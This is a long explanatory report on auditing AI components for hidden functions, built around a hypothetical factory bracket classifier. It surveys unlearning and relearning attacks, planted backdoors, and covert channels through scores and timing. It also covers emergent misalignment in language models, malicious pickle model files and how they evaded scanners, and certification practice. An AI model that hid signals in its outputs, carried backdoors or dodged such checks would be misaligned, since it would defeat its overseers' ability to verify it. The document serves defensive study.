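None of these studies examined an ordinary image classifier, so they don't show whether one has ever learned to plan. An auditor could apply the same methods to the bracket classifier, but would first have to decide what to look for. The researchers who studied chess and Sokoban knew the rules and could label thousands of positions with the moves that followed. It is much less clear what a plan in the bracket classifier would be about. If the auditor suspected that the classifier was trying to get the supplier's contract renewed, a probe would need photographs labelled according to whether the classifier expected renewal, and nobody knows how to label them.

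The auditor might also test the wrong photographs. Jenner and colleagues chose positions in which look-ahead was likely, and look-ahead would have been harder to detect in an average position. A classifier that planned only when a date stamp showed the end of the quarter would look like a simple sorting rule in most tests. A probe that reads information along a single direction could miss a plan that the network stores in a more complicated form, and a malicious trainer could choose such a form.

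An unsuccessful search should reassure the auditor more if the method usually succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose the auditor starts with a 1% suspicion that the classifier contains a plan. If the method would detect a plan 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the suspicion only to 0.7%. If it would detect one 95% of the time, the suspicion falls to 0.05%. TrojAI measured such success rates for backdoors by planting thousands of them. To measure them for planning in image classifiers, researchers would have to train classifiers that plan, mix them with ordinary ones, and see whether other people could tell them apart.

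## Experiments in training or cutting a model down to one task

An auditor has less to search for if a model can do little besides its task. Developers can try to build such a model in several ways. They can train a new network on task data alone, or distil a small network from a large one. They can prune a large network by deleting the parts the task doesn't need, or train it further to suppress its other skills, which is called unlearning. They can also filter unwanted material out of the training data.

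Michaud and colleagues tried to make single-task models by training, distillation and pruning. They found that some narrow skills are very hard to learn on their own, and that pruning a broad network down to one skill often leaves others in place.

### Learning a hard task through easier ones

The main test uses strings of zeros and ones, in which some digits are switches and the rest are data. Each switch selects its own group of data digits, and the network has to output whether that group contains an odd or even number of ones. If several switches are on, it has to output whether the total number of ones across their groups is odd or even.

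Suppose switch A selects the first two data digits, switch B selects the last two, and the data are 1, 0, 1, 1. With only A on, the selected digits include one 1, so the answer is "odd". With only B on, they include two 1s, so the answer is "even". With both on, they include three 1s, so the answer is "odd". A network that already has the answers for A and B needs only one more step to get the combined answer, because an odd number plus an even number is always odd.

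The real strings had 64 data digits and four switches, each selecting four digits. The target task was the case with all four switches on, which depends on 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on this task alone, and none learned it within two billion samples. When they gave a fifth of the samples to the target task and a fifth to each of the four single-switch tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the target task, typically within 200 million samples in total.

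The task is hard because a network that keeps track of 15 of the 16 digits is still right only half the time, so training gets no signal that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The broadly trained networks probably computed each small group in one layer and combined the results in the next. Networks with only one hidden layer succeeded less often, in 19 of 40 cases, and took much longer.

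Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. Inspecting brackets is probably more like driving in this respect, because a network that spots only the largest cracks already makes fewer errors than one that guesses. Training on a narrow task alone is harder with language. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) trained a language model from random weights on only specialised data, and it scored nearly 0% because it never learned to write basic sentences.

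### Skills that survive pruning

If a task does require broad training, a developer can try to cut the skill out afterwards. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of odd-or-even tasks and tried to keep one family while deleting the other. They switched off each neuron *g* in turn and gave it the score

*s*(*g*) = |average error with *g* − average error without *g*|,

measured on the wanted task. They deleted the neurons with the lowest scores, then trained the remaining network on the wanted task for 1,000 steps. This was too short to learn the task from nothing, so any skill that came back must have partly survived. The wanted skill came back, but even in networks pruned as hard as this allowed, some of the unwanted skill was often recoverable too.

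Ordinary training does not push a network to keep its skills in separate neurons. If some neurons each carry part of two skills, deleting any of them damages both skills, and keeping enough of them for one skill preserves part of the other. The overlap varied greatly with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill completely.

The researchers then trained the networks for another 10,000 steps on the wanted task with a sparsity penalty, minimising

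error + *λ* × (sum of the lengths of all neurons' weights),

where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A neuron with weights 0.3 and 0.4 has length 0.5. The penalty uses the length instead of its square, so shrinking a weak neuron to zero saves as much as taking the same amount off a strong one. Neurons that don't help with the wanted task therefore tend to disappear. After this training, the researchers could prune the network much further, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

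### Even digits and Python programs

They also compared the methods on more natural tasks. One was to recognise only the even digits in a standard collection of handwritten digits, with at least 97% accuracy. They started from a general digit classifier with two layers of 1,200 neurons. For a given final size, pruning this network generally took fewer training examples than distilling a small network from it or training one from scratch. Pruning could also reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other two methods couldn't.

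The other task was to predict the next piece of text in Python programs. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, quickly made its predictions worse, but a little further training on Python restored them. The pruned model was then better than a model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, either from scratch or by distillation from a larger Llama. The sparsity penalty was less useful here than on the odd-or-even tasks, since pruning without it was more efficient overall.

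After the extra training, models pruned at random did about as well on Python as models pruned of their lowest-scoring parts. Careful selection should have helped if Llama's Python skills were in separate neurons, so this result casts doubt on whether pruning makes a model narrow. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test the pruned digit and language models on anything outside the narrow task, so the even-digit classifier might still contain most of what it needs to recognise a 7.

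*PruneForget* (2026) uses examples of the unwanted material to choose which parts of an image model to prune. This should target the cuts better, but the developer has to know what the unwanted material is.

### How to tell whether a skill is gone

A model can behave as if it lacked a skill and still have it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a second, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle in both languages until their outputs were almost the same. Any test of behaviour would have indicated that the bilingual model knew no Korean. But when they retrained both models on Korean text, it learned the language much faster than the oracle did. The same happened with models trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

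The speed of relearning is therefore a better test than behaviour, provided there is a suitable model for comparison. To check whether the bracket classifier can distinguish workers' hands, an auditor could train both it and a fresh network of the same design on photographs of hands. If the bracket classifier learned much faster, it would already contain useful features, although they might have arisen by accident.

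*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a variant for factual knowledge. The auditor divides the facts that a model is supposed to have forgotten into two sets, retrains the model on one, and tests it on the other. If the facts are unrelated, relearning the first set can't teach the model the second, so any facts it recovers from the second set must still have been in its weights. Deeb and Roger ran tests of this type in 2024 and recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge.

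According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), retraining on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU, a leading unlearning method, had suppressed. *KUDA* (2026) notes that storing the weights at lower numerical precision can also bring knowledge back. Companies often do this to fit a model onto a cheaper chip, so a factory could accidentally undo a supplier's unlearning.

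An auditor can also search for inputs that draw the skill out, without changing the weights. *REBEL* (2026) does this by evolving prompts over many rounds, and reports that standard measures of forgetting, including some that use relearning, can greatly underestimate how much is recoverable. The tests can prove that a skill is still there and measure how much harder it has become to recover. They can't prove that it is absent, because a failed attempt shows only that this much effort was not enough.

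A later user could also teach the model a skill it lacks. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) treats resistance to later learning as a separate goal, including for skills the model never had.

### Copying a model into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues found a way to make unlearning harder to reverse. They suppressed the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the resulting model. The new network relearned the skill much more slowly than the model it imitated, and in some cases almost as slowly as a network that had never been trained on the unwanted material.

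Copying a model into a fresh network tends to discard abilities that don't affect the outputs during copying. Lee and colleagues made their copies after unlearning had removed most signs of the unwanted skill from the outputs. The smaller copies of the coded smile detectors, however, still revealed people's gender, because the code was in the scores that the copies learned to match. For the bracket factory, copying could remove a dormant backdoor whose trigger never appears in the photographs used for copying, but it would preserve a glove code in the scores.

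Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the copy from

(1 − *α*) × suppressed weights + *αβ* × random noise,

where *α* sets how much of the old network to replace and *β* sets the strength of the noise. It then trains the copy to imitate the undamaged, suppressed model. A larger *α* makes the unwanted skill harder to recover but requires more training. At its strongest setting in the small experiments, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

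The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model from Google. UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but it also lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the copy too briefly.

### Leaving material out of the training data

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of removing knowledge afterwards, but it requires deciding what to leave out before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep them ignorant of biology that might help somebody make a weapon. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a text classifier late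 in training to keep some harmless documents that the list would have excluded.

Always picking the longest answer on the original multiple-choice test gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering didn't harm their general abilities.

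Filtering also held up far better under retraining than safeguards added afterwards. The filtered models still had less knowledge of the missing biology than an unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (word pieces) of it. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal response to unwanted topics, but had no effect on the filtered models.

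However, a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The best filtered model needed 13 times as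 much medical text to catch up with an ordinary model as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, did.

Filters also miss things. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents. Their own filtered models could still recognise medicine, since a simple probe could separate medical words from other words almost as well in them as in an unfiltered model. This matters more for a classifier than for a model that answers questions, because a hidden function may only need to recognise something. A bracket classifier that has never seen a glove could still respond differently when one appears, even though it can't know what gloves are for. Similarly, gender classifiers trained on faces of a single race still distinguished other races.

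### Classifiers made from general language models

Many companies use classifiers to screen what people type into chatbots, and many of these classifiers began as general language models. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) lists WildGuard, built on Mistral-7B, and Meta's Llama Guard 3, built on Llama 3.1.

It isn't clear how much of the original models' general ability remains after the specialised training. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) describes how training all of a language model's weights on a specialised task can make it forget general abilities. But Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that such training usually leaves the abilities in place and puts a thin "wrapper" around them. Both can be true, because a model can lose the use of an ability while keeping most of what it needs to recover it.

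A classifier's design also affects how well it does unrelated tasks. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) presents several safety classifiers and tests them on such tasks. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, two compact versions scored 1% and 8%. A larger version, built to handle custom categories, scored 59%, compared with 70% for the general model it came from. The compact versions behave narrowly, but these scores don't show how fast they could relearn the task.

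Sasaki and colleagues tried to make a model forget everything except one subject. Most unlearning needs a list of things to forget, but theirs needs only examples of what to keep. The model generates varied text of its own, and training pushes its predictions on that text towards pure guesswork while continuing to teach it medicine. The training objective is

*λ* × (predictability of the model's own text) + (1 − *λ*) × (error on medical examples).

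Before the treatment, the smallest Llama model tested gave harmful answers to about half of a set of "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals. Afterward it gave almost none, and it kept most of its medical ability. Whenever its predictions on an input looked like guesses, the program running it returned a fixed refusal.

The model kept some of its other abilities. On easy science questions with four options, its score fell from 59% to 41%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the questions it could still answer were about health and biology, which are close to medicine. When Sasaki and colleagues trained one of the treated models on 400 ordinary instructions, it again gave harmful answers in about 40% of cases. They conclude that the method had suppressed the harmful abilities without fully erasing them.

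An approach that takes fewer resources is to leave the model's abilities in place and train it to refuse anything outside its job. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared ways to do this in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. In one experiment, they allowed Mistral-7B to do six kinds of language task, such as judging film reviews and summarising articles. The methods that involved training used maths and programming requests as examples of what to refuse. They then tested the methods on question answering and general requests, such as writing a recipe, which had not been among the examples.

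| Method | Refused maths and programming | Refused other off-topic requests | Wrongly refused permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start of the prompt | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| Training on example refusals | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 100% | 54% | 1% |
| Circuit breaking | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| Separate probe that reads the model's internal values | 100% | 91% | 19% |

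An auditor who tested only maths and programming would have rated training on example refusals a near-complete success. This training worked much better with more varied examples. Yunis and colleagues also compared the models' internal values before and after training. Training on example refusals or on preferred answers had changed them only near the end of the request, so most of the general model still worked as before.

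*OffTopicEval* (2025) found that none of the models it tested reliably refused requests outside an assigned role, although reminding a model of the role or the question helped substantially.

A classifier whose interface returns only a label can't write a recipe, whatever abilities remain in the model. Those abilities still matter because anyone who obtains the model file can use them. They can also affect which label the classifier chooses, for instance if the text it is judging contains instructions that a general language model would follow.

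### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a general model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues trained models on the same code but presented it as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone can't have caused it.

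Training on data other than code can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to about 41%. The effect varies between questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

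This suggests that the training draws on something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this idea by identifying a small set of internal directions in Qwen2.5-14B that were present before the narrow training and seem to represent a type of character. Blocking these directions during training lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Strengthening them in the original model, without any training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. That is good evidence for one model, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats it as an open question why such narrow training has such broad effects in general. It also reports that the faults depend on the training set. Training on insecure code tends to lead to control-seeking and privacy violations, while training on incorrect advice tends to lead to directly harmful recommendations.

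All these experiments used models that answer in text, not image classifiers. A small bracket classifier trained from scratch would have no such character. But if the supplier adapted a large general model, the factory can't assume that training on brackets changed only how the model handles brackets. An auditor should also test the model on other kinds of images, including ones the factory never expects to encounter.

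### Drexler's proposal to compress the learner

Four years before his general case for AI services, Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed limiting what a component knows by making it as small as possible. MDL stands for minimum description length, the number of bits in the shortest description of something. Drexler had in mind a future in which AI systems can build better AI systems but nobody understands how they work inside. He suggested these steps:

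1. Use a powerful system to rewrite a learning program so that it is as short as possible but can still learn a wide range of subjects.
2. Teach each copy of this learner one speciality, from material that people have checked.
3. Compress each specialist again, keeping only what its task requires. This can also remove its ability to learn.
4. Start every new job from the same saved state.

Removing unneeded abilities by compression relies on the fact that knowledge takes up space. A program can be good at learning languages without containing any vocabulary, so compression would remove the vocabulary, and the program couldn't work out Chinese words by reasoning alone. A plan to act in the outside world also requires facts about that world. If the task doesn't need the plan, compression should tend to remove it, even if nobody knows it is there.

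The later experiments support parts of Drexler's proposal. Filtering training data can keep a model ignorant of a subject even after a lot of retraining. Copying into fresh networks lets developers discard some abilities without locating them. The odd-or-even task is less of a problem for Drexler than it may seem, because his learners would study general skills before specialising. But it suggests that the teaching material sometimes has to be broader than the task, which gives the specialist more to draw inferences from. Drexler acknowledged that the extent of such inferences may be "extraordinarily hard to judge", and GPT-2's French is a small example.

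The compression itself has less support. No practical method finds the shortest version of a neural network. When Michaud and colleagues pruned networks without the sparsity penalty, the networks often kept part of the skill they were supposed to lose. Drexler also warned that his techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because people could combine harmless specialists into a system with dangerous abilities.

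Still, a small file guarantees a limit on how much a network can store, which no behavioural test can do. A network with 20,000 weights of 8 bits each holds at most 160,000 bits, the equivalent of about 20,000 characters of text, so it can't contain an encyclopedia. A model with a billion weights at the same precision could hold a gigabyte. The limit rules out large bodies of knowledge but not small hidden functions. For example, a rule that returns "sound" whenever one corner of the photograph is blue would fit easily into either network.

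## Confinement and certification in working systems

A cap on the size of the file that stores a classifier's weights applies regardless of what the weights mean. Engineers can also restrict the computer that runs the classifier without understanding how the classifier works. In the bracket factory, they could run it on a machine with no network connection, wipe the machine's working memory after each photograph, avoid retraining the classifier on brackets it has sorted, and release only the label.

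Without an outside connection, a program hidden in the supplier's delivery can't send anything out or receive instructions. Wiping the memory means an output can depend only on the current photograph and on what training stored in the weights, so the component can't collect observations and release them later. The ban on retraining keeps the labels from shaping the next version of the classifier. Releasing only labels discards the scores, where a malicious trainer can encode a second answer.

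*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing body of work that applies the same approach to AI agents that browse the web and run programs, treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits outside it. This is difficult because the permissions an agent needs change with every request, and its decisions are hard to separate from its actions. A bracket classifier is much easier to confine because it has the same task every day and acts only through its label. Christodorescu and colleagues also warn against relying on another model to enforce the limits. A guard that blocks 99% of forbidden actions still leaves 1% for an attacker to find, so the factory should enforce the limits with ordinary code or, better, by leaving out the cable that a forbidden action would need.

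### How much an output can carry

An output with *k* possible values carries at most log₂ *k* bits. A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among 1,000 labels carries at most about 10. The table applies these limits to a million images.

| What the interface releases | Maximum per image | Maximum for a million images |
|---|---|---|
| One of two labels | 1 bit | 125 kilobytes |
| One of 1,000 labels | about 10 bits | 1.25 megabytes |
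| One 32-bit score | 32 bits | 4 megabytes |
| A 32-bit score for each of 1,000 labels | 32,000 bits | 4 gigabytes |

A classifier that gives each of a million images one of 1,000 possible labels could send 10 million bits through the labels alone, enough for a couple of novels. At 10,000 brackets a day, the bracket classifier's labels can carry at most 10,000 bits a day, while its two scores could carry up to 640,000. A component would have to give up useful sorting to reach these limits, and it could send far less if it kept its labels accurate.

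The component may also convey information through how long it takes to answer. If it can vary this delay, and somebody can distinguish 1,000 different delays, the timing carries another 10 bits per photograph. The factory can close this channel by releasing every label at a fixed interval after the photograph, long enough for the slowest case. It should also limit who can submit photographs, because a supplier could have stored another customer's data in the weights and arranged for the labels on certain photographs to reveal it, one bit per photograph.

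### One wrong label is enough

Confinement limits how much a component can reveal, but it doesn't make the labels correct, and a single wrong label is enough to let a particular cracked bracket through. A method that removes a backdoor without detecting it would help, but nobody has one for photographs of brackets, so the factory needs some other check on the label.

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) propose a design for driverless freight trains that uses neural networks only to interpret camera images. Conventional software, which engineers can certify under existing railway standards, does the rest. Three separate modules, each with two channels, check for obstacles on the track, and the system accepts a result only if all three agree. Otherwise it defaults to the safe response. The researchers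 estimate by calculation that the proposed design would fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours at speeds up to 120 km/h. They consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now.

Suppose the factory buys three classifiers, each of which misses 2% of faulty brackets, and keeps a bracket only if all three label it "sound". If their errors are independent, only 0.02³ of the faulty brackets get through, or eight in a million. If one of the classifiers has a blue-paint backdoor, the other two together still miss only 0.02², or four in 10,000. However, this arrangement wastes more sound brackets. If each classifier wrongly rejects 1% of them, together they reject about 3%, and a single malicious classifier can halt production by rejecting everything.

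This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the classifiers fail independently. If 0.5% of faulty brackets have cracks that no camera can see, all three classifiers will miss them, and the true rate will be more than 600 times the calculated one. The three suppliers may also have started from the same public network or bought the same training photographs, and then one poisoned source could corrupt all three classifiers. A different kind of sensor helps more than a fourth camera. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding units based on other technologies, and the factory could use ultrasound, which surface paint is unlikely to affect in the same way.

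People can check labels too. Suppose a backdoor lets through ten bad brackets a day, and an inspector examines a random 1% of the brackets that pass. The inspector has about a 10% chance of finding at least one bad bracket on a given day, and a 95% chance within a month. But if the backdoor lets through only one bad bracket, that bracket has a 99% chance of escaping. The inspector should choose the sample after the classifier has returned its labels, so that nothing in the photographs can indicate which brackets the inspector will check.

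The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), warns that operators may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Under its approach, an AI tool used by an aviation company may need no formal approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does need approval if people rely on the outputs without such checks. Having an inspector verify every label would defeat the purpose of the bracket classifier.

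### Model files that run code

So far we have treated the supplier's file as only a list of weights. In practice it may also contain a program, which can do harm before the classifier processes any photographs.

Most AI developers program in Python, and many save their models in its built-in format, pickle. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding an object. When somebody loads the file, a small interpreter carries out the instructions in order, even if nobody goes on to use the model. Some of these instructions can call almost any Python function, including one that runs commands on the computer.

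In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two such models on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Each file began with code that connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever was at that address control of the user's computer. The site's scanner had not flagged the files, probably in part because of their unusual compression. The compression also stopped the standard loading function from opening them, so they may have been a trial run.

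The files were also broken partway through, and ReversingLabs tested whether this affected scanning. Its researchers made a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to the disk, and the scanner correctly warned about it. When they inserted one stray byte just before the end, the scanner reported an error and no longer identified the dangerous function. Loading the file also failed, but only after the code had run, because the interpreter executes each instruction as it reads it. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and changed the scanner.

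An earlier search of the site, in 2024, also found models with malicious code. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about 20% of the flagged models opened this kind of remote connection. Many apparently came from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have uploaded them as tests, but loading such a file is dangerous either way.

Scanners of this type search for functions on a forbidden list. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) got two models of their own past two leading scanners. One used functions missing from the lists, and the other called forbidden functions indirectly. A safer loader permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used AI library, has such a loader, but it rejected at least one model in 15% of the popular pickle-only collections that Kellas and colleagues examined. Their own tool analyses each library's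 source code to determine which functions its models legitimately need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 80% of the 252 harmless ones.

### Files that hold only numbers

A simpler solution is a format that can't contain instructions. In 2022, Hugging Face introduced SafeTensors, which stores only weight values, and independent auditors have since examined it. Kellas and colleagues note that two other formats, ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, allow operations that an attacker could misuse in some settings, though nobody has reported a real attack. In March 2025, about 45% of the model collections with at least 1,000 downloads a month still included files in the older pickle format, and 21% offered nothing else.

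Weights also need code that specifies how to combine them. For a standard design, the user's own software already contains that code. For a new design, the supplier usually provides it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 36,697 collections on Hugging Face that rely on code from the supplier, or 1.7% of about 2.1 million. To load one, the user switches on an option called "trust remote code", and the supplier's program then runs with all the user's privileges. An attacker could exploit this by publishing an altered copy of a popular model, taking over a trusted account, or tampering with the copy stored on the user's machine.

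Siddiq and colleagues ran several code-checking tools on these collections. One tool found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the collections on Hugging Face, but over three quarters of its findings were a minor fault in how programs handle errors, which suggests carelessness more than malice. They also tried scanners that Hugging Face uses, which found nothing in the code that runs during loading. This is weak evidence of safety, because those scanners mainly examine saved model files, not the programs beside them.

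The bracket factory can avoid most of this trouble. It can require a standard network design, accept only a file of numbers, and run the network with its own code or a third party's, so that none of the supplier's code runs on its machine. However, the glove code and the blue-paint backdoor can both consist entirely of ordinary weights, so a file in even the safest format can contain either. The format limits the component to the network's arithmetic, but it doesn't show what that arithmetic computes.

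### Innocuity

Aviation regulators have long had to decide what to do about functions that nobody asked for. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began work with industry and NASA on a short list of properties that would justify approving any piece of equipment for an aircraft. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains the three that resulted:

- Intent means that the written specification correctly and completely captures what people want.
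- Correctness means that the product meets the specification under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity means that any part of the product the specification doesn't require has "no unacceptable impact".

Holloway discusses why the third property doesn't forbid all extra parts. Engineers often reuse an existing component when they need only some of its functions, and removing the rest may be impractical. A two-label classifier built on a large general network is an extreme case. The innocuity requirement would let the network keep its ability to distinguish gloves or recognise dogs if these abilities did no harm. Showing that the extra abilities are harmless is a more realistic aim than proving that the classifier does nothing else.

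Holloway defines an unacceptable impact as one that compromises the safety assessment, so what counts as harm depends on that assessment. The blue-paint backdoor would clearly compromise it, but the glove code might not, because it reveals who was on shift without affecting any brackets. To exclude the glove code, the factory would have to add "the outputs must not identify workers" to the specification, and that requirement would then come under intent and correctness.

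Holloway says these three properties are assumed to be sufficient, but nobody has conclusively demonstrated it. His document isn't official guidance. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, a later NASA paper, lists the belief that the properties apply only to aviation as a common misconception.

### Why code coverage doesn't carry over

To show innocuity, engineers must find the parts that the specification doesn't require. With conventional software, they write tests based on the specification, run them, and record which lines of code ran. If no test reached a line, either a test is missing or the line serves no stated requirement. Suppose a dishonest programmer has added the instruction "if the corner is blue, return 'sound'". No test includes a blue corner, so the second half of the instruction never runs, and the coverage report lists it as unexecuted.

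A neural network has no such unused lines. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. With the blue-paint backdoor, the computer performs the same multiplications for a clean bracket as for a painted one, and only the numbers differ. An auditor could instead record which ReLU units output a positive value, but a unit that helps detect blue paint may also respond to blue reflections on ordinary brackets. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement, as they can with a line of code.

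Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) try to apply the three properties to a neural network anyway in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report published by the FAA. Their hypothetical system uses three cameras, on the nose and wings, to keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Networks estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line, and the autopilot steers. They assign the system to level A, aviation's strictest assurance level, which covers functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

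For each property, Paul and colleagues build a structured argument from premises that would need supporting evidence. The arguments connect facts about the network, such as its accuracy and training data, to the ways the whole aircraft could fail. They also place a requirement on the flight management system, which receives the networks' estimates. This requirement limits the consequences of a bad estimate without explaining the error, much as a second sensor does in the bracket factory. The FAA and NASA are considering the three properties as an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards don't fit, but the report by Paul and colleagues isn't FAA policy, and nobody has certified an aircraft system on this basis at level A.

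### Aviation rules at the end of 2026

Regulators have started with much less critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests efficient cruising altitudes. It is classed as level D, which means a failure has only minor consequences, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets existing regulations, including its training data, its test results and the conditions in which it may operate.

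The European regulator, EASA, is writing general guidance first. It proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its AI concept paper and took comments until August 12. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no person present.

Both regulators are also taking part in work on an international standard that the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are developing together, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The organisations' presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In early December 2026, the web page of EUROCAE's AI working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of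 December 31.

The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in use, and only up to level C. The bracket classifier would fit. But the first issue leaves out information security, and the working group's separate report on it is also a draft. The standard is therefore designed to catch honest mistakes, such as gaps in the training data. A supplier who planted a backdoor could still produce much of the required paperwork.

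The FAA is instead concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and says too little about testing the finished one. An auditor checking for a hidden function needs to examine both, because training records don't show whether somebody replaced the weights afterwards.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA uses "unintended behavior" to mean what a model does with inputs outside the conditions it was designed for. A bracket with blue paint on it would probably count as one, and the factory could try to reject any photograph that looked unusual. The glove code operates on ordinary photographs, so it wouldn't be unintended behavior in the FAA's sense.

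### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Arms control has a version of this problem in which neither side trusts the other. A treaty might require a country to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads, and inspectors would want to confirm that the warheads they are shown are real. They could measure the gamma-ray spectrum, which depends on the materials and their arrangement, but the spectrum would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design.

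The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation, analyses it internally, and displays only "pass" or "fail". Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that both sides must trust the device, but for different reasons. The host country must be sure that it leaks nothing, even when it malfunctions. The inspectors must be sure that the result reflects a real measurement and that no hidden switch can change it. Specialists call the first check certification and the second authentication. The two checks correspond to Lampson's two worries about a borrowed program, that it might leak data and that it might perform poorly.

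The checks conflict because each side wants control of the device. Glaser told Princeton University (2019) that a host who owns the weapon and controls the inspection could build a machine that "always gives you a green light when you want it to". If the inspectors built it, the host would worry about what they had hidden inside, and would not want them to take it home after it had measured a real warhead. According to Kütt and Glaser, nobody had satisfied both sides in about thirty years of research. Most earlier prototypes relied on fairly complex hardware or software. One ran Windows XP, and an earlier device from Kütt and Glaser's own group ran Linux on a modern chip whose design is secret.

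### A detector built around a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser instead used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, for their warhead detector. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit, and built a working copy from separate transistors. The chip's age also helps, because its makers could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat a warhead detector designed forty years later.

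The device compares each object with a template, which is a measurement of an object known to be genuine. The steps are:

1. A crystal detector registers 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes.
2. The computer sorts them by energy into 256 channels, using a known radioactive source to calibrate the scale.
3. It merges the channels into 12 broad bins.
4. It compares the bins with the template by computing

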